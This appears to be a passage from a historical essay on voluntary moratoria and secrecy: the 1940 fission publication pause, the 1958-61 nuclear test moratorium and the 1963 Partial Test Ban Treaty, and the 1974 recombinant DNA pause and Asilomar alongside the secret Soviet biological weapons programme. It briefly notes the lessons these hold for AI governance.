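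Withholding the results would only have delayed German physicists. The discovery of fission was already public, and they could have counted the neutrons themselves, though the experiment demanded skill and a strong radioactive source. But even a short delay could have mattered, because war broke out in September, less than five months after the French paper, and scientists in Britain and France then stopped publishing on fission without any pact.

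### The American papers of 1940

American physicists kept publishing after the war began because the United States was still neutral. Szilard hoped that the government's new committee on uranium would address secrecy. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who had not yet established their reputations, since they would lose most by not publishing. The committee did neither, and at its meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

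Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* in February to delay his paper on the design of a nuclear reactor, and he had persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was in proof.

The most valuable secret was Anderson and Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons. This meant that graphite could serve as the moderator in a natural-uranium reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper. This time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi did not publish it.

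Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard another dangerous paper in May. He had worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of that process without noticing its relevance to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

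By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was setting up a voluntary system for reviewing fission papers before publication. Smyth dates his proposal to an April meeting of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a small committee and told the editors whether to print them. The committee let harmless papers through, and in his letters proposing the plan to the editors, Breit said he expected to publish the rest eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research, and Smyth reports complete cooperation from the country's scientists.

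Since the spring of 1939, France had fallen, and physicists who had rejected secrecy a few months earlier now accepted it. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis." The plan also had fewer ways to fail, because it needed the agreement of only a handful of American editors, and the foreign laboratories most likely to publish the same results had already stopped publishing. Soviet physicists were still publishing, but they did not have the key measurements.

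The system preserved scientific credit, as Breit had promised. After the war, John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, asked whether he could print the withheld papers on plutonium. APS News (2024) quotes his view that they contained nothing that Smyth's official history had not already indicated. Tate had consulted the scientists who wrote the papers, and they wanted them published.

The 1940 pause on publishing fission results did not restrain the technology itself, and nobody intended it to. The physicists continued their experiments and began asking the government for more money. Much of the restraint on publishing was also brief. Smyth notes that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, so hardly any papers reached the review committee.

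### What outsiders learned from the silence

Withholding the carbon result may have damaged the German programme. German physicists measured carbon later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, a Russian history, Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) blame the German failure mainly on poor strategic choices and ineffective organisation. A correct value for carbon would have removed only one of the programme's several obstacles.

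The same figure for carbon's neutron absorption would have been useful in the Soviet Union. In a review at a 1940 conference, Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, discussed which materials could sustain a chain reaction. He preferred heavy water for use with ordinary uranium. He mentioned carbon as a possibility for enriched uranium if it absorbed few enough neutrons, which Fermi already knew it did.

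Earlier Western publications were still helping outsiders. In February 1941 the Soviet physicist V.A. Maslov wrote to the defence commissar to urge military use of atomic energy. His letter, published by the Wilson Center's archive as Maslov (1941), *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, begins its argument with the results of numerous recent research papers.

Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. While serving in the armed forces, he looked through recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany and found no reference to the subject (Pais, 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*). He correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to plead for a Soviet effort, complaining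 that officials had ignored his earlier letters.

Outsiders could easily tell that something was going on. American science bodies had publicly announced "voluntary censorship", and Time reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. When everyone in a busy field stops publishing, the gap is noticeable. To hide it, the insiders would have had to keep publishing plausible but harmless work. Breit's committee did pass innocuous papers, but it could not make up for the ones nobody was writing.

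The effect of Flerov's letter is easy to overrate. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Uchastie v atomnom proekte SSSR*, a history of the Leningrad institute where Flerov and Kurchatov had worked, write that Soviet intelligence had the text of a British government report on the feasibility of an atomic bomb by October 1941. They add that the fate of Flerov's original letters is still unclear. In a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, The New York Review of Books doubted whether the letter by itself would have made a difference, and credited the intelligence reports with making Stalin think seriously about the matter. The order to resume uranium research came on 28 September 1942, but the work went slowly and became a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

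The Soviet Union therefore learned more from stolen information than from the silence in journals. Researchers who study this period for lessons about AI disagree on what Szilard achieved, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* contrasts two of their views. Katja Grace credits him with limited or ambiguous success, partly because his campaign probably contributed to the later censorship. Toby Ord is more sceptical of secrecy in general, because spies kept the Soviet Union close behind even when the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, had military security. Both can be right, since Breit's system kept results from journal readers but could not stop spies.

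### A moratorium made of statements

Nuclear tests are much harder to hide than unpublished papers. By the mid-1950s both superpowers were exploding hydrogen bombs, and the radioactive fallout had created public pressure to stop. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had been calling for a ban for some years, announced that it was halting its tests unilaterally. This put political pressure on the American government, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. But the United States and Britain continued testing, and by late September the Soviet Union was testing again.

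That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that an international control system could detect violations of a test ban. In response, President Eisenhower offered on 22 August to stop American tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). A treaty could then extend the halt year by year if inspections worked and the parties made progress on wider disarmament. Eisenhower meant the pause to give diplomats time to negotiate a firmer agreement.

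The offer also gave everyone a deadline for testing. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported a last-minute series of small American tests in Nevada, and the Soviet Union tested intensively in the Arctic until the end of October. More than twice as many nuclear tests took place worldwide in 1958 as in 1957.

The United States and Britain stopped on 31 October, but the Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the first days of November. In a *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its offer. He nevertheless continued the halt "for the time being" and hoped that Moscow would follow. It did, and none of the three powers carried out a full nuclear test for almost 34 months. (American scientists did run laboratory experiments with tiny fission yields, below that of a pound of explosive,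 which their government did not count as tests.)

No treaty or joint document bound the three governments. Each had made its own public statements, which changed over time:

- In October 1958 the United States and Britain committed themselves to one year, provided that their monitoring systems detected no Soviet explosions.
- In August 1959 both extended this to 31 December, because the talks were making little progress. The Soviet Union then announced that it would not resume until somebody else did, as Time reported.
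- On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower let the American commitment expire. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he considered the United States free to resume and promised only to announce this in advance.

From January 1960, the halt continued even though the United States no longer promised to observe it. France, which had made no such promise, exploded a bomb of about 70 kilotons in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February. By the summer of 1961 it had carried out four tests.

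On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first device on 1 September. President Kennedy ordered new underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place on 15 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history, with a yield of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | Total tests | Yield above ground, megatons |
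|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 | 55 | 10 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 116 | 57 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 | 71 | 87 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 | 178 | 170 |

*Published counts differ by a few tests, and the yields are rounded estimates.*

In 1961 and 1962 the four countries carried out 249 tests, compared with 171 in 1957 and 1958, and the yield above ground was almost four times as high. The moratorium had probably only postponed some of these tests. Nobody can say how many it prevented altogether, because the countries were expanding their weapons programmes and might have tested heavily in 1959 and 1960 without it.

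### Why the moratorium collapsed

The French tests are the most obvious possible outside cause of the moratorium's end, but they gave Moscow an argument for resuming and probably little more. They met the literal condition of the Soviet promise, since another country had now tested. France was also an American ally, and when the Soviet government resumed testing, it complained that France had been testing while the other Western powers negotiated. But it had waited more than eighteen months after the first French test, and France had tested four times by then. Those tests had a combined yield of less than a tenth of a megaton, which was hardly a military reason for a Soviet series a thousand times as large.

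Berlin explains the timing better. In June 1961 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev renewed his demand that the Western powers leave the city, and on 13 August East Germany began to build the Wall. The Soviet announcement referred to the crisis and to new weapons of enormous power, so intimidation was very likely one purpose. The White House (1961) called Berlin a pretext, arguing that the Soviet Union had created the crisis itself and had been blocking the test-ban talks since March. This was one side's account, issued on the day of the Soviet announcement, but if it is right about March, the Soviet position hardened before the worst of the crisis. The moratorium had also survived Khrushchev's first ultimatum over Berlin, which came in November 1958, the same month that all three powers stopped testing.

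Khrushchev also had a technical motive. By the end of 1958 the United States had exploded nearly 200 nuclear devices and the Soviet Union about 80. A freeze preserved the American advantage in experience, and Soviet designers had new warheads they wanted to test.

There is strong evidence that the Soviet Union prepared its tests in secret. A country cannot organise dozens of tests, including several of many megatons, in the two days between an announcement and the first explosion. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists on 10 July that testing would resume, and angrily rejected Sakharov's objections. Kennedy said in March 1962 that secret preparations had been under way for many months. These preparations do not explain why the Soviet Union wanted to test, but they gave it a head start. The United States carried out a small underground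 test within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet test.

No country ended the moratorium by cheating in secret, so the lack of verification was not to blame in the simplest sense. American instruments had detected the Soviet tests of November 1958 within days, and in 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume testing. The Soviet preparations hurt the United States, and the control system under discussion in Geneva would probably have missed them because it would have looked for explosions.

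Verification did matter indirectly, because disagreement about how to verify a ban on underground tests kept the negotiators from finishing a treaty. New American data suggested that small ones were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. In a statement in December 1959, Eisenhower accused Soviet experts of refusing to consider the problem seriously. The Soviet government regarded large numbers of foreign inspectors on its territory as potential spies. The moratorium therefore had to last far longer than the one year Eisenhower had planned.

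The loose terms made the moratorium easy to leave. By 1961 the Americans had already declared themselves free to test, and the Soviet Union could cite French testing. A fixed term might have forced the three governments to renew their commitments openly or explain why they would not. But it could not have prevented anyone from secretly preparing to test when it expired, and the rush of tests in October 1958, just before the moratorium began, shows how states use a known date. An agreement to give several months' notice would have dealt more directly with the problem of surprise resumption.

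The Berlin crisis and the wish to catch up in weapons design together explain the Soviet decision to resume testing better than French testing does. Because the moratorium's terms were weak, the decision did Khrushchev little harm and caught the Americans unprepared.

### The treaty of 1963

Two years later the same three governments agreed on a ban that lasted, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground explosions as long as the debris stays within the testing country's borders. More than a hundred other countries joined, but France and China refused.

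The exception for underground tests removed the dispute over on-site inspections, which had stalled the talks for years. Wind carries radioactive debris from an explosion in the air, and aircraft can collect it thousands of kilometres away. The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, in this way, and Truman announced it less than four weeks later. Underground explosions produce mainly seismic waves, so checking a suspicious tremor might have required a visit to the site. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven such inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Once the negotiators excluded underground tests from the ban, they needed no inspectors and completed the text in less than two weeks.

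The narrower ban also required much less. Both superpowers could continue to develop warheads, and roughly two-thirds of all their tests came after 1963. By the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about easy agreements, this was shallow cooperation, so the high compliance is weak evidence that the two would have kept to a complete ban. But the treaty did make both give up a kind of testing they had been doing on a huge scale, and it benefited people's health.

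Underground testing also made outsiders less dangerous to the treaty's members. If France or China tested in the air, the members could match any advance in weapon design without leaving the treaty, whereas under the moratorium they would have had to end the pause. Any member could also withdraw on three months' notice if the danger became serious. The American military insisted on keeping its laboratories active and its atmospheric test sites ready, which reduced the advantage to be gained from another surprise resumption of testing like that of 1961.

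The danger from fallout depends on the total amount released, so the treaty could remove most of it without including every country. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and France began testing in the Pacific in 1966. Over the following years, their atmospheric tests totaled about 31 megatons, less than a fifth of what the treaty's members had exploded in the air in 1962 alone. The treaty did much less to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, where each new nuclear power mattered in itself. China became a nuclear power and France developed a hydrogen bomb, both outside the treaty.

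France and China never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but both eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. France stopped in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice, and China carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980.

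## 1969 to 1992: the recombinant DNA pause and the Soviet weapons programme

France and China openly refused the 1963 test ban. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the treaty banning biological weapons and sent scientists to the conference that ended the biologists' moratorium on gene splicing, while running a secret biological weapons programme throughout.

### What biologists feared

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join a piece of one organism's DNA to the DNA of another. If they put the combined molecule into a bacterium, the bacterium copied it each time it divided, which gave researchers many copies of a single gene to study. Some already hoped to make medicines this way.

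The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria. Biologists feared that a gene from a tumour virus, or one for resistance to antibiotics, might escape from a laboratory inside *E. coli* and spread. Laboratory habits made this more plausible. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and they still transferred cultures by sucking them into a tube plugged with cotton. (Fredrickson was director of the NIH when it issued its rules for this research, so he is describing a controversy in which he took part.)

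The earliest pause involved a single laboratory. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students was interested in reproducing the virus's DNA in bacteria. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Berg's first reaction "was that this was absurd", according to an interview quoted in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Rowe, 2026). But after talking to other scientists, he decided he could not promise the risk was zero. That autumn he told his group to postpone the part of the experiment that used *E. coli*.

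The danger was speculative. In January 1973 about 100 scientists met to review what they knew about tumour viruses and found no proven case of one causing cancer in people. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available information showed no change in their cancer rates.

At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described results that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had obtained with a new, easier method of splicing DNA. Somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the study.

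### From the letter to the guidelines

Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July, eleven scientists signed a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking others not to do the two types of experiment described earlier. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile work. They also set out how the pause could end, asking the NIH to form a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and calling for an international meeting early in 1975.

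Boyer and Cohen both signed, so the pause included two of the people best placed to do the deferred experiments. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who had not signed, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum. He pledged to stop his ongoing experiments of the first type and wanted some of the restrictions tightened. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson was hostile, partly because *Nature*'s version of the letter omitted a word and so appeared to ban research he had been doing for years. He wished the Americans had presented their statement "less pompously".

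About 150 scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 of those invited were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. On the second day James Watson, another signer, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer of the NIH immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

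The evidence had hardly changed. Fredrickson points out that scientists had put off the experiments that could have measured the danger. A longer pause on the same terms would have left them almost as ignorant, so they needed a way to resume work despite the uncertainty. They decided to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, also argued for using organisms too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

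On the third evening several lawyers explained what courts might do to a scientist whose organism harmed somebody. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly for a sentence Brenner proposed: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." They agreed that some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg.

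The NIH's new advisory committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, so there was almost no gap between the moratorium and the rules that replaced it.

Full guidelines followed in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine describes their two scales of precautions. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers. Biological containment had three levels, the second of which required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH did not relax the Asilomar restrictions substantially until the end of 1978, so a seven-month pause led to almost four years of strict rules.

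### Why laboratories complied

Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists universally observed the moratorium despite widespread consternation. The National Library of Medicine also says that they universally observed it, but may be relying on his account. Nobody inspected laboratories during those seven months, so the claim means only that no violation has come to light.

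That is better evidence than it may seem, because a university scientist had little to gain from a secret violation. Scientists earn credit by publishing first, and anyone who published a deferred experiment would have exposed the breach. But this safeguard works only on people who want to publish, so it would not have exposed a violation by a military laboratory and might have missed one by a company.

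The same community was less careful with another voluntary rule. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, worked with hybrid viruses that he considered potentially hazardous. In 1971 Watson, the new director of Cold Spring Harbor, demanded samples and listed ways he could force Lewis to supply them. The NIH later agreed to share such viruses only with researchers who signed a memorandum about precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them did not follow it. It was much harder for colleagues to see what a scientist did with a sample than to see a published experiment.

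Several conditions helped the 1974 moratorium:

- **Few laboratories could do the work.** Most were in the United States and Western Europe, and their leading scientists met constantly at conferences. Berg could invite much of the field's elite to one meeting.
- **They depended on a few funders.** The NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and also gave grants to European laboratories. In Britain the Medical Research Council supported most of the important ones, and it set up its own working party to respond to the American letter.
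- **The pause was short.** The signers had asked for a meeting early in the new year, so a laboratory that waited could expect a decision within months.
- **Scientists could see how it would end.** They needed only to agree on precautions, which did not require proof that the work was safe.

The funders' power explains compliance with the guidelines better than compliance with the letter, which carried no penalty. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* credits the NIH with the resources and scientific authority to set laboratory standards, but the NIH began setting them only after the pause ended. Until then, the pause's short length and the signers' standing probably mattered more. Scientists also had a selfish reason to cooperate. Berg writes that they had a stake in the research continuing and did not want to leave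 the rules to others.

The pause was also easier to keep because nobody was yet making money from the work, so a scientist who waited seven months lost some time and perhaps a discovery, but no sales. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the conference's own report, noted that the new techniques had no practical application so far.

The political backlash came later and surprised the scientists. Towns, states and Congress debated bills to control the research, and some opponents went to court to stop it. Berg told a senator that for him and many colleagues the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine. Scientists who remembered this had a reason to keep quiet about the next hazard they noticed. By 2004 Berg saw the exercise more favourably, and credited the scientists' openness with winning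 the public's trust and helping them avoid restrictive national laws.

### Companies and an undisclosed patent

The NIH could withhold grants from universities, but it had no such power over companies that took no grants. Imperiale and Casadevall's finding that these companies complied voluntarily is therefore important, but it is hard to say how thoroughly they complied. Companies often keep their research confidential, and academic publication did not regularly expose their work.

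Companies had reasons to cooperate. Scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle had been at Asilomar and had heard the arguments for caution, as well as the lawyers' warnings about negligence. A company that ignored widely accepted precautions would have had a poor defence in court if something escaped. Legislators were already considering binding controls, and an open breach by industry could have led them to pass the law that companies wanted to avoid. Compliance also became easier as the NIH relaxed the rules. These motives are plausible but undocumented. By 1991 Fredrickson could describe the guidelines as governing both public and private use of the technology in the United States.

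Matthew Cobb, a zoologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that a few weeks before the conference, Berg discovered that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key splicing technique. If the news had come out, the scientists might have appeared to want safety rules mainly so that they could resume work and get rich. South Seattle Emerald reports that Berg kept the news to himself because he believed it would probably wreck the meeting. The participants therefore voted to end the pause without knowing that the two universities stood to profit from the technique.

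### The American halt and the convention

Governments had been dealing with biological weapons separately. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, with American and foreign journalists watching, and converted the facilities to other uses.

The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally and lost unusually little by doing so. Zilinskas quotes the American judgement that the weapons "lacked military usefulness". The country kept its nuclear arsenal, so it could give them up without knowing whether its rival would do the same.

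Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons worldwide. The Soviet Union initially opposed the idea but accepted it in 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to Leitenberg, the superpowers removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. Countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but gives inspectors no right to enter laboratories. It came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar.

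The Soviet leadership approved an expansion of its secret biological weapons programme a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme became illegal when the convention took effect in 1975.

### How Soviet leaders read the American renunciation

The Soviet officials who distrusted Nixon's announcement got a chance to check it in August 1972, when a team led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer research laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. Even a thorough tour could not have ruled out secret work elsewhere, and Soviet officials who believed that the programme continued supposed that it had moved to universities and private companies.

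The FBI and the US Army were encouraging this belief. Since 1965 they had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons, and after November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the United States still had a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The operation was still running while Soviet leaders were deciding what to do.

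Historians have disagreed about the deception's effect, and one of them has apparently changed his emphasis. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, thought the deception might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former officials and scientists that it had not influenced the decision to violate the convention. He added that the Central Committee documents he had obtained never mention it. Those documents date from 1986 to 1992, however, so they reveal little about what leaders believed in 1971. The operation was reckless whatever its effect, because a country that disarms alone depends on others believing that it has disarmed.

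In 1970 a US Army journal published a speculative article about future biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably mistook it for a sign of policy, because a Soviet military journal would hardly have printed such a piece without official approval.

Distrust was only part of the explanation, and the biologists' need for money may have mattered more. For decades the Soviet state had suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin and Khrushchev supported, and few Soviet biologists understood the new methods. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist in his thirties and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, did most to persuade the leadership to back the programme. He supposedly remarked that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, then added, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal,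 but the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed largely agreed on his role.

His ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought a country with a growing nuclear arsenal didn't need biological weapons, much as the Americans had concluded. Smirnov could answer them by pointing to an alleged American programme based on genetic engineering. He may have believed the programme existed, but he would have had reason to promote the claim either way.

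China was another motive. The Soviet Union and China had fought on their border in 1969, and the General Staff worried about the size of China's population. Many of the former weapons scientists interviewed named China as the intended target. If they were right, the Soviet military would have had a reason to continue even if it had fully trusted Nixon's word.

All of this is a reconstruction, because the scientists who later talked were not cleared for the highest-level discussions and heard some of what they knew from military colleagues.

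### Biopreparat

To do a great deal of biology without attracting attention, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of vaccines and other medicines but took its direction from the Ministry of Defence. A secret edict had called for it in 1971, and an order formally established it on 24 April 1974, one week after Berg's committee met at MIT.

CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where Leitenberg worked, says Biopreparat's task was to manage a programme to create disease strains that had never existed in nature. The defence, agriculture and health ministries had their own facilities. Several factories were ready to begin mass production if a major war seemed likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the whole effort by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

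Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief until he left for the United States, has called the Soviet weapons programme "the darkest conspiracy of the Cold War". Defectors' accounts are essential because the military archives are closed, but they need checking. Alibek describes huge stockpiles intended for use against the United States and its allies. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not have reached any American state except Alaska, and found no evidence for reports of biological warheads on intercontinental missiles.

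He also reports that the stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of conventional, unmodified strains. After almost two decades and enormous spending, Soviet scientists had modified organisms in the laboratory, but these had not replaced the older weapons. The threat from genetic engineering was real, but the technology developed much more slowly than its promoters had presumably promised.

Soviet biologists relied on open Western science throughout. Aleksandr Baev, who founded the country's first laboratory of molecular biology and bacterial genetics in 1972, recalled that a 1969 paper in *Nature* and news of American funding for genetics had alerted him to what was coming. According to Rowe's excerpt, in 1980 the weapons programme sent one of its young scientists for six months to a laboratory in Cambridge, where his hosts welcomed him in good faith.

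Baev was also at Asilomar. Fredrickson's list of participants names five Soviet scientists, two more than the South Seattle Emerald counts. Two came from the Moscow institute that Ovchinnikov directed. A later director said the institute was among those assigned to carry out the secret decrees. Cobb writes that members of the delegation were involved in the weapons programme, but the Soviet authorities kept such work tightly compartmentalised, and it is unclear how much each of the five knew in February 1975. At the end of the meeting, a spokesman for the Soviet group said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

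### Why the conference left weapons out

The organisers knew about biological warfare, but Berg later said in an interview that they had "focused on the science" and had not discussed it. David Baltimore, another organiser, admitted that they had believed "somewhat naively" that there was a treaty and that everyone observed it. In a 2004 article, Berg gives a different reason. He lists weapons among several questions that still seemed far in the future, and says that the meeting had to focus on the more immediate health risks of experiments that laboratories were already planning.

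Susan Wright, a historian of the controversy, gives a less charitable explanation. In an email quoted in *Spineless again*, a post by Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of risky research, she describes the conference as a political event meant to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. In her view, the organisers therefore had to exclude military and industrial uses. These explanations are compatible, because a narrow agenda made agreement possible in three and a half days and also kept the decision with scientists.

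The organisers soon had some doubts about the treaty. On 22 May 1975 Baltimore wrote to Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, to ask whether the convention prohibited making recombinant DNA for weapons and whether other signatories might interpret it differently. The questions were sensible, but the Soviet Union's violation did not depend on a loophole in the wording.

### How the programme came to light

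Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from the programme, reached the West in 1989. Zilinskas dates his defection to March, while Leitenberg dates the defection of a facility director, apparently the same man, to late October. In March 1990 the American and British governments secretly knew enough to ask Moscow to end the programme. Over the next sixteen months, their leaders and diplomats raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times.

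Gorbachev denied that the Soviet weapons programme existed. Politburo records show that he knew about it, and that the leadership had been discussing since 1986 whether to destroy the stockpiles but keep the rest of the programme. Military officials were also lying to him about the details. By then he was struggling to hold the Soviet Union together and had turned to hardliners for support.

Boris Yeltsin made his public admission in 1992, under American pressure, and promised to abolish the programme, but he left in place the military officials who had run it. That September, after further defections, Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain promising access to its military biological facilities. Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.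 Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to claiming that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

The United States did not revive its own weapons programme in response. It had never made its renunciation conditional on Soviet behaviour, and proof of cheating did not change its view of how useful the weapons were.

### Did the pause succeed?

People who regard the moratorium as a success can argue that it was aimed at accidents, an additive risk. The chance of an accident rose with the number of risky experiments, even if the harm from a single accident might spread, as Brenner warned when he said that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

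This argument is right about what the pause could do, but it is not evidence that the pause prevented any accidents. Berg reports that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without documented harm to public health, and he accepts that those who saw no danger in 1974 were right. The pause imposed little burden, and the hazard it guarded against turned out to be very small. Its more solid achievement was giving scientists time to agree on precautions before the work became widespread.

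The moratorium also did nothing to reduce the risk of accidents at Soviet laboratories. In 1937, decades before gene splicing, a scientist in the early Soviet weapons programme unknowingly infected himself and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people, and all three died.

The moratorium left the Soviet weapons programme untouched, so critics can argue that it failed at what mattered most. They are right that deliberately made weapons were a greater danger than a careless experiment with gut bacteria, and because one state could build them alone, restraint elsewhere offered little protection. But the criticism expects too much of the moratorium. The Soviet leadership had made its decision more than two years before the letter appeared, and nobody had designed the letter to stop a military programme.

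The pause was also too short to slow the Soviet programme much by depriving it of Western research. Even if all Soviet progress had depended on the deferred experiments, the pause would have delayed the programme by only seven months. A serious delay would have required Western biologists to stop publishing and receiving visitors for years, which would have greatly harmed medicine. Even that would have left the conventional stockpile intact, since those weapons did not need gene splicing.

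The Biological Weapons Convention was meant to restrain states, but it had no inspections and failed to stop the Soviet Union. The Asilomar organisers are less to blame, but they relied on a treaty they had not examined closely instead of discussing military use. Such a discussion would probably not have uncovered Biopreparat, but it might have made Western laboratories warier about whom they were training.

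### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 some 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

The participants drafted statements called entreaties rather than a single conclusion, and published the 27 that at least a tenth of those attending endorsed. One is titled "Condemning and Making Obsolete Biological Weapons". Yousif Shamoo, a biologist at Rice University, argued that violations of the convention had made a renewed condemnation necessary, according to the university's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. But a statement by scientists cannot supply the missing inspections, and Cobb, who took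 part in the debates on biological warfare, calls the convention "largely toothless".

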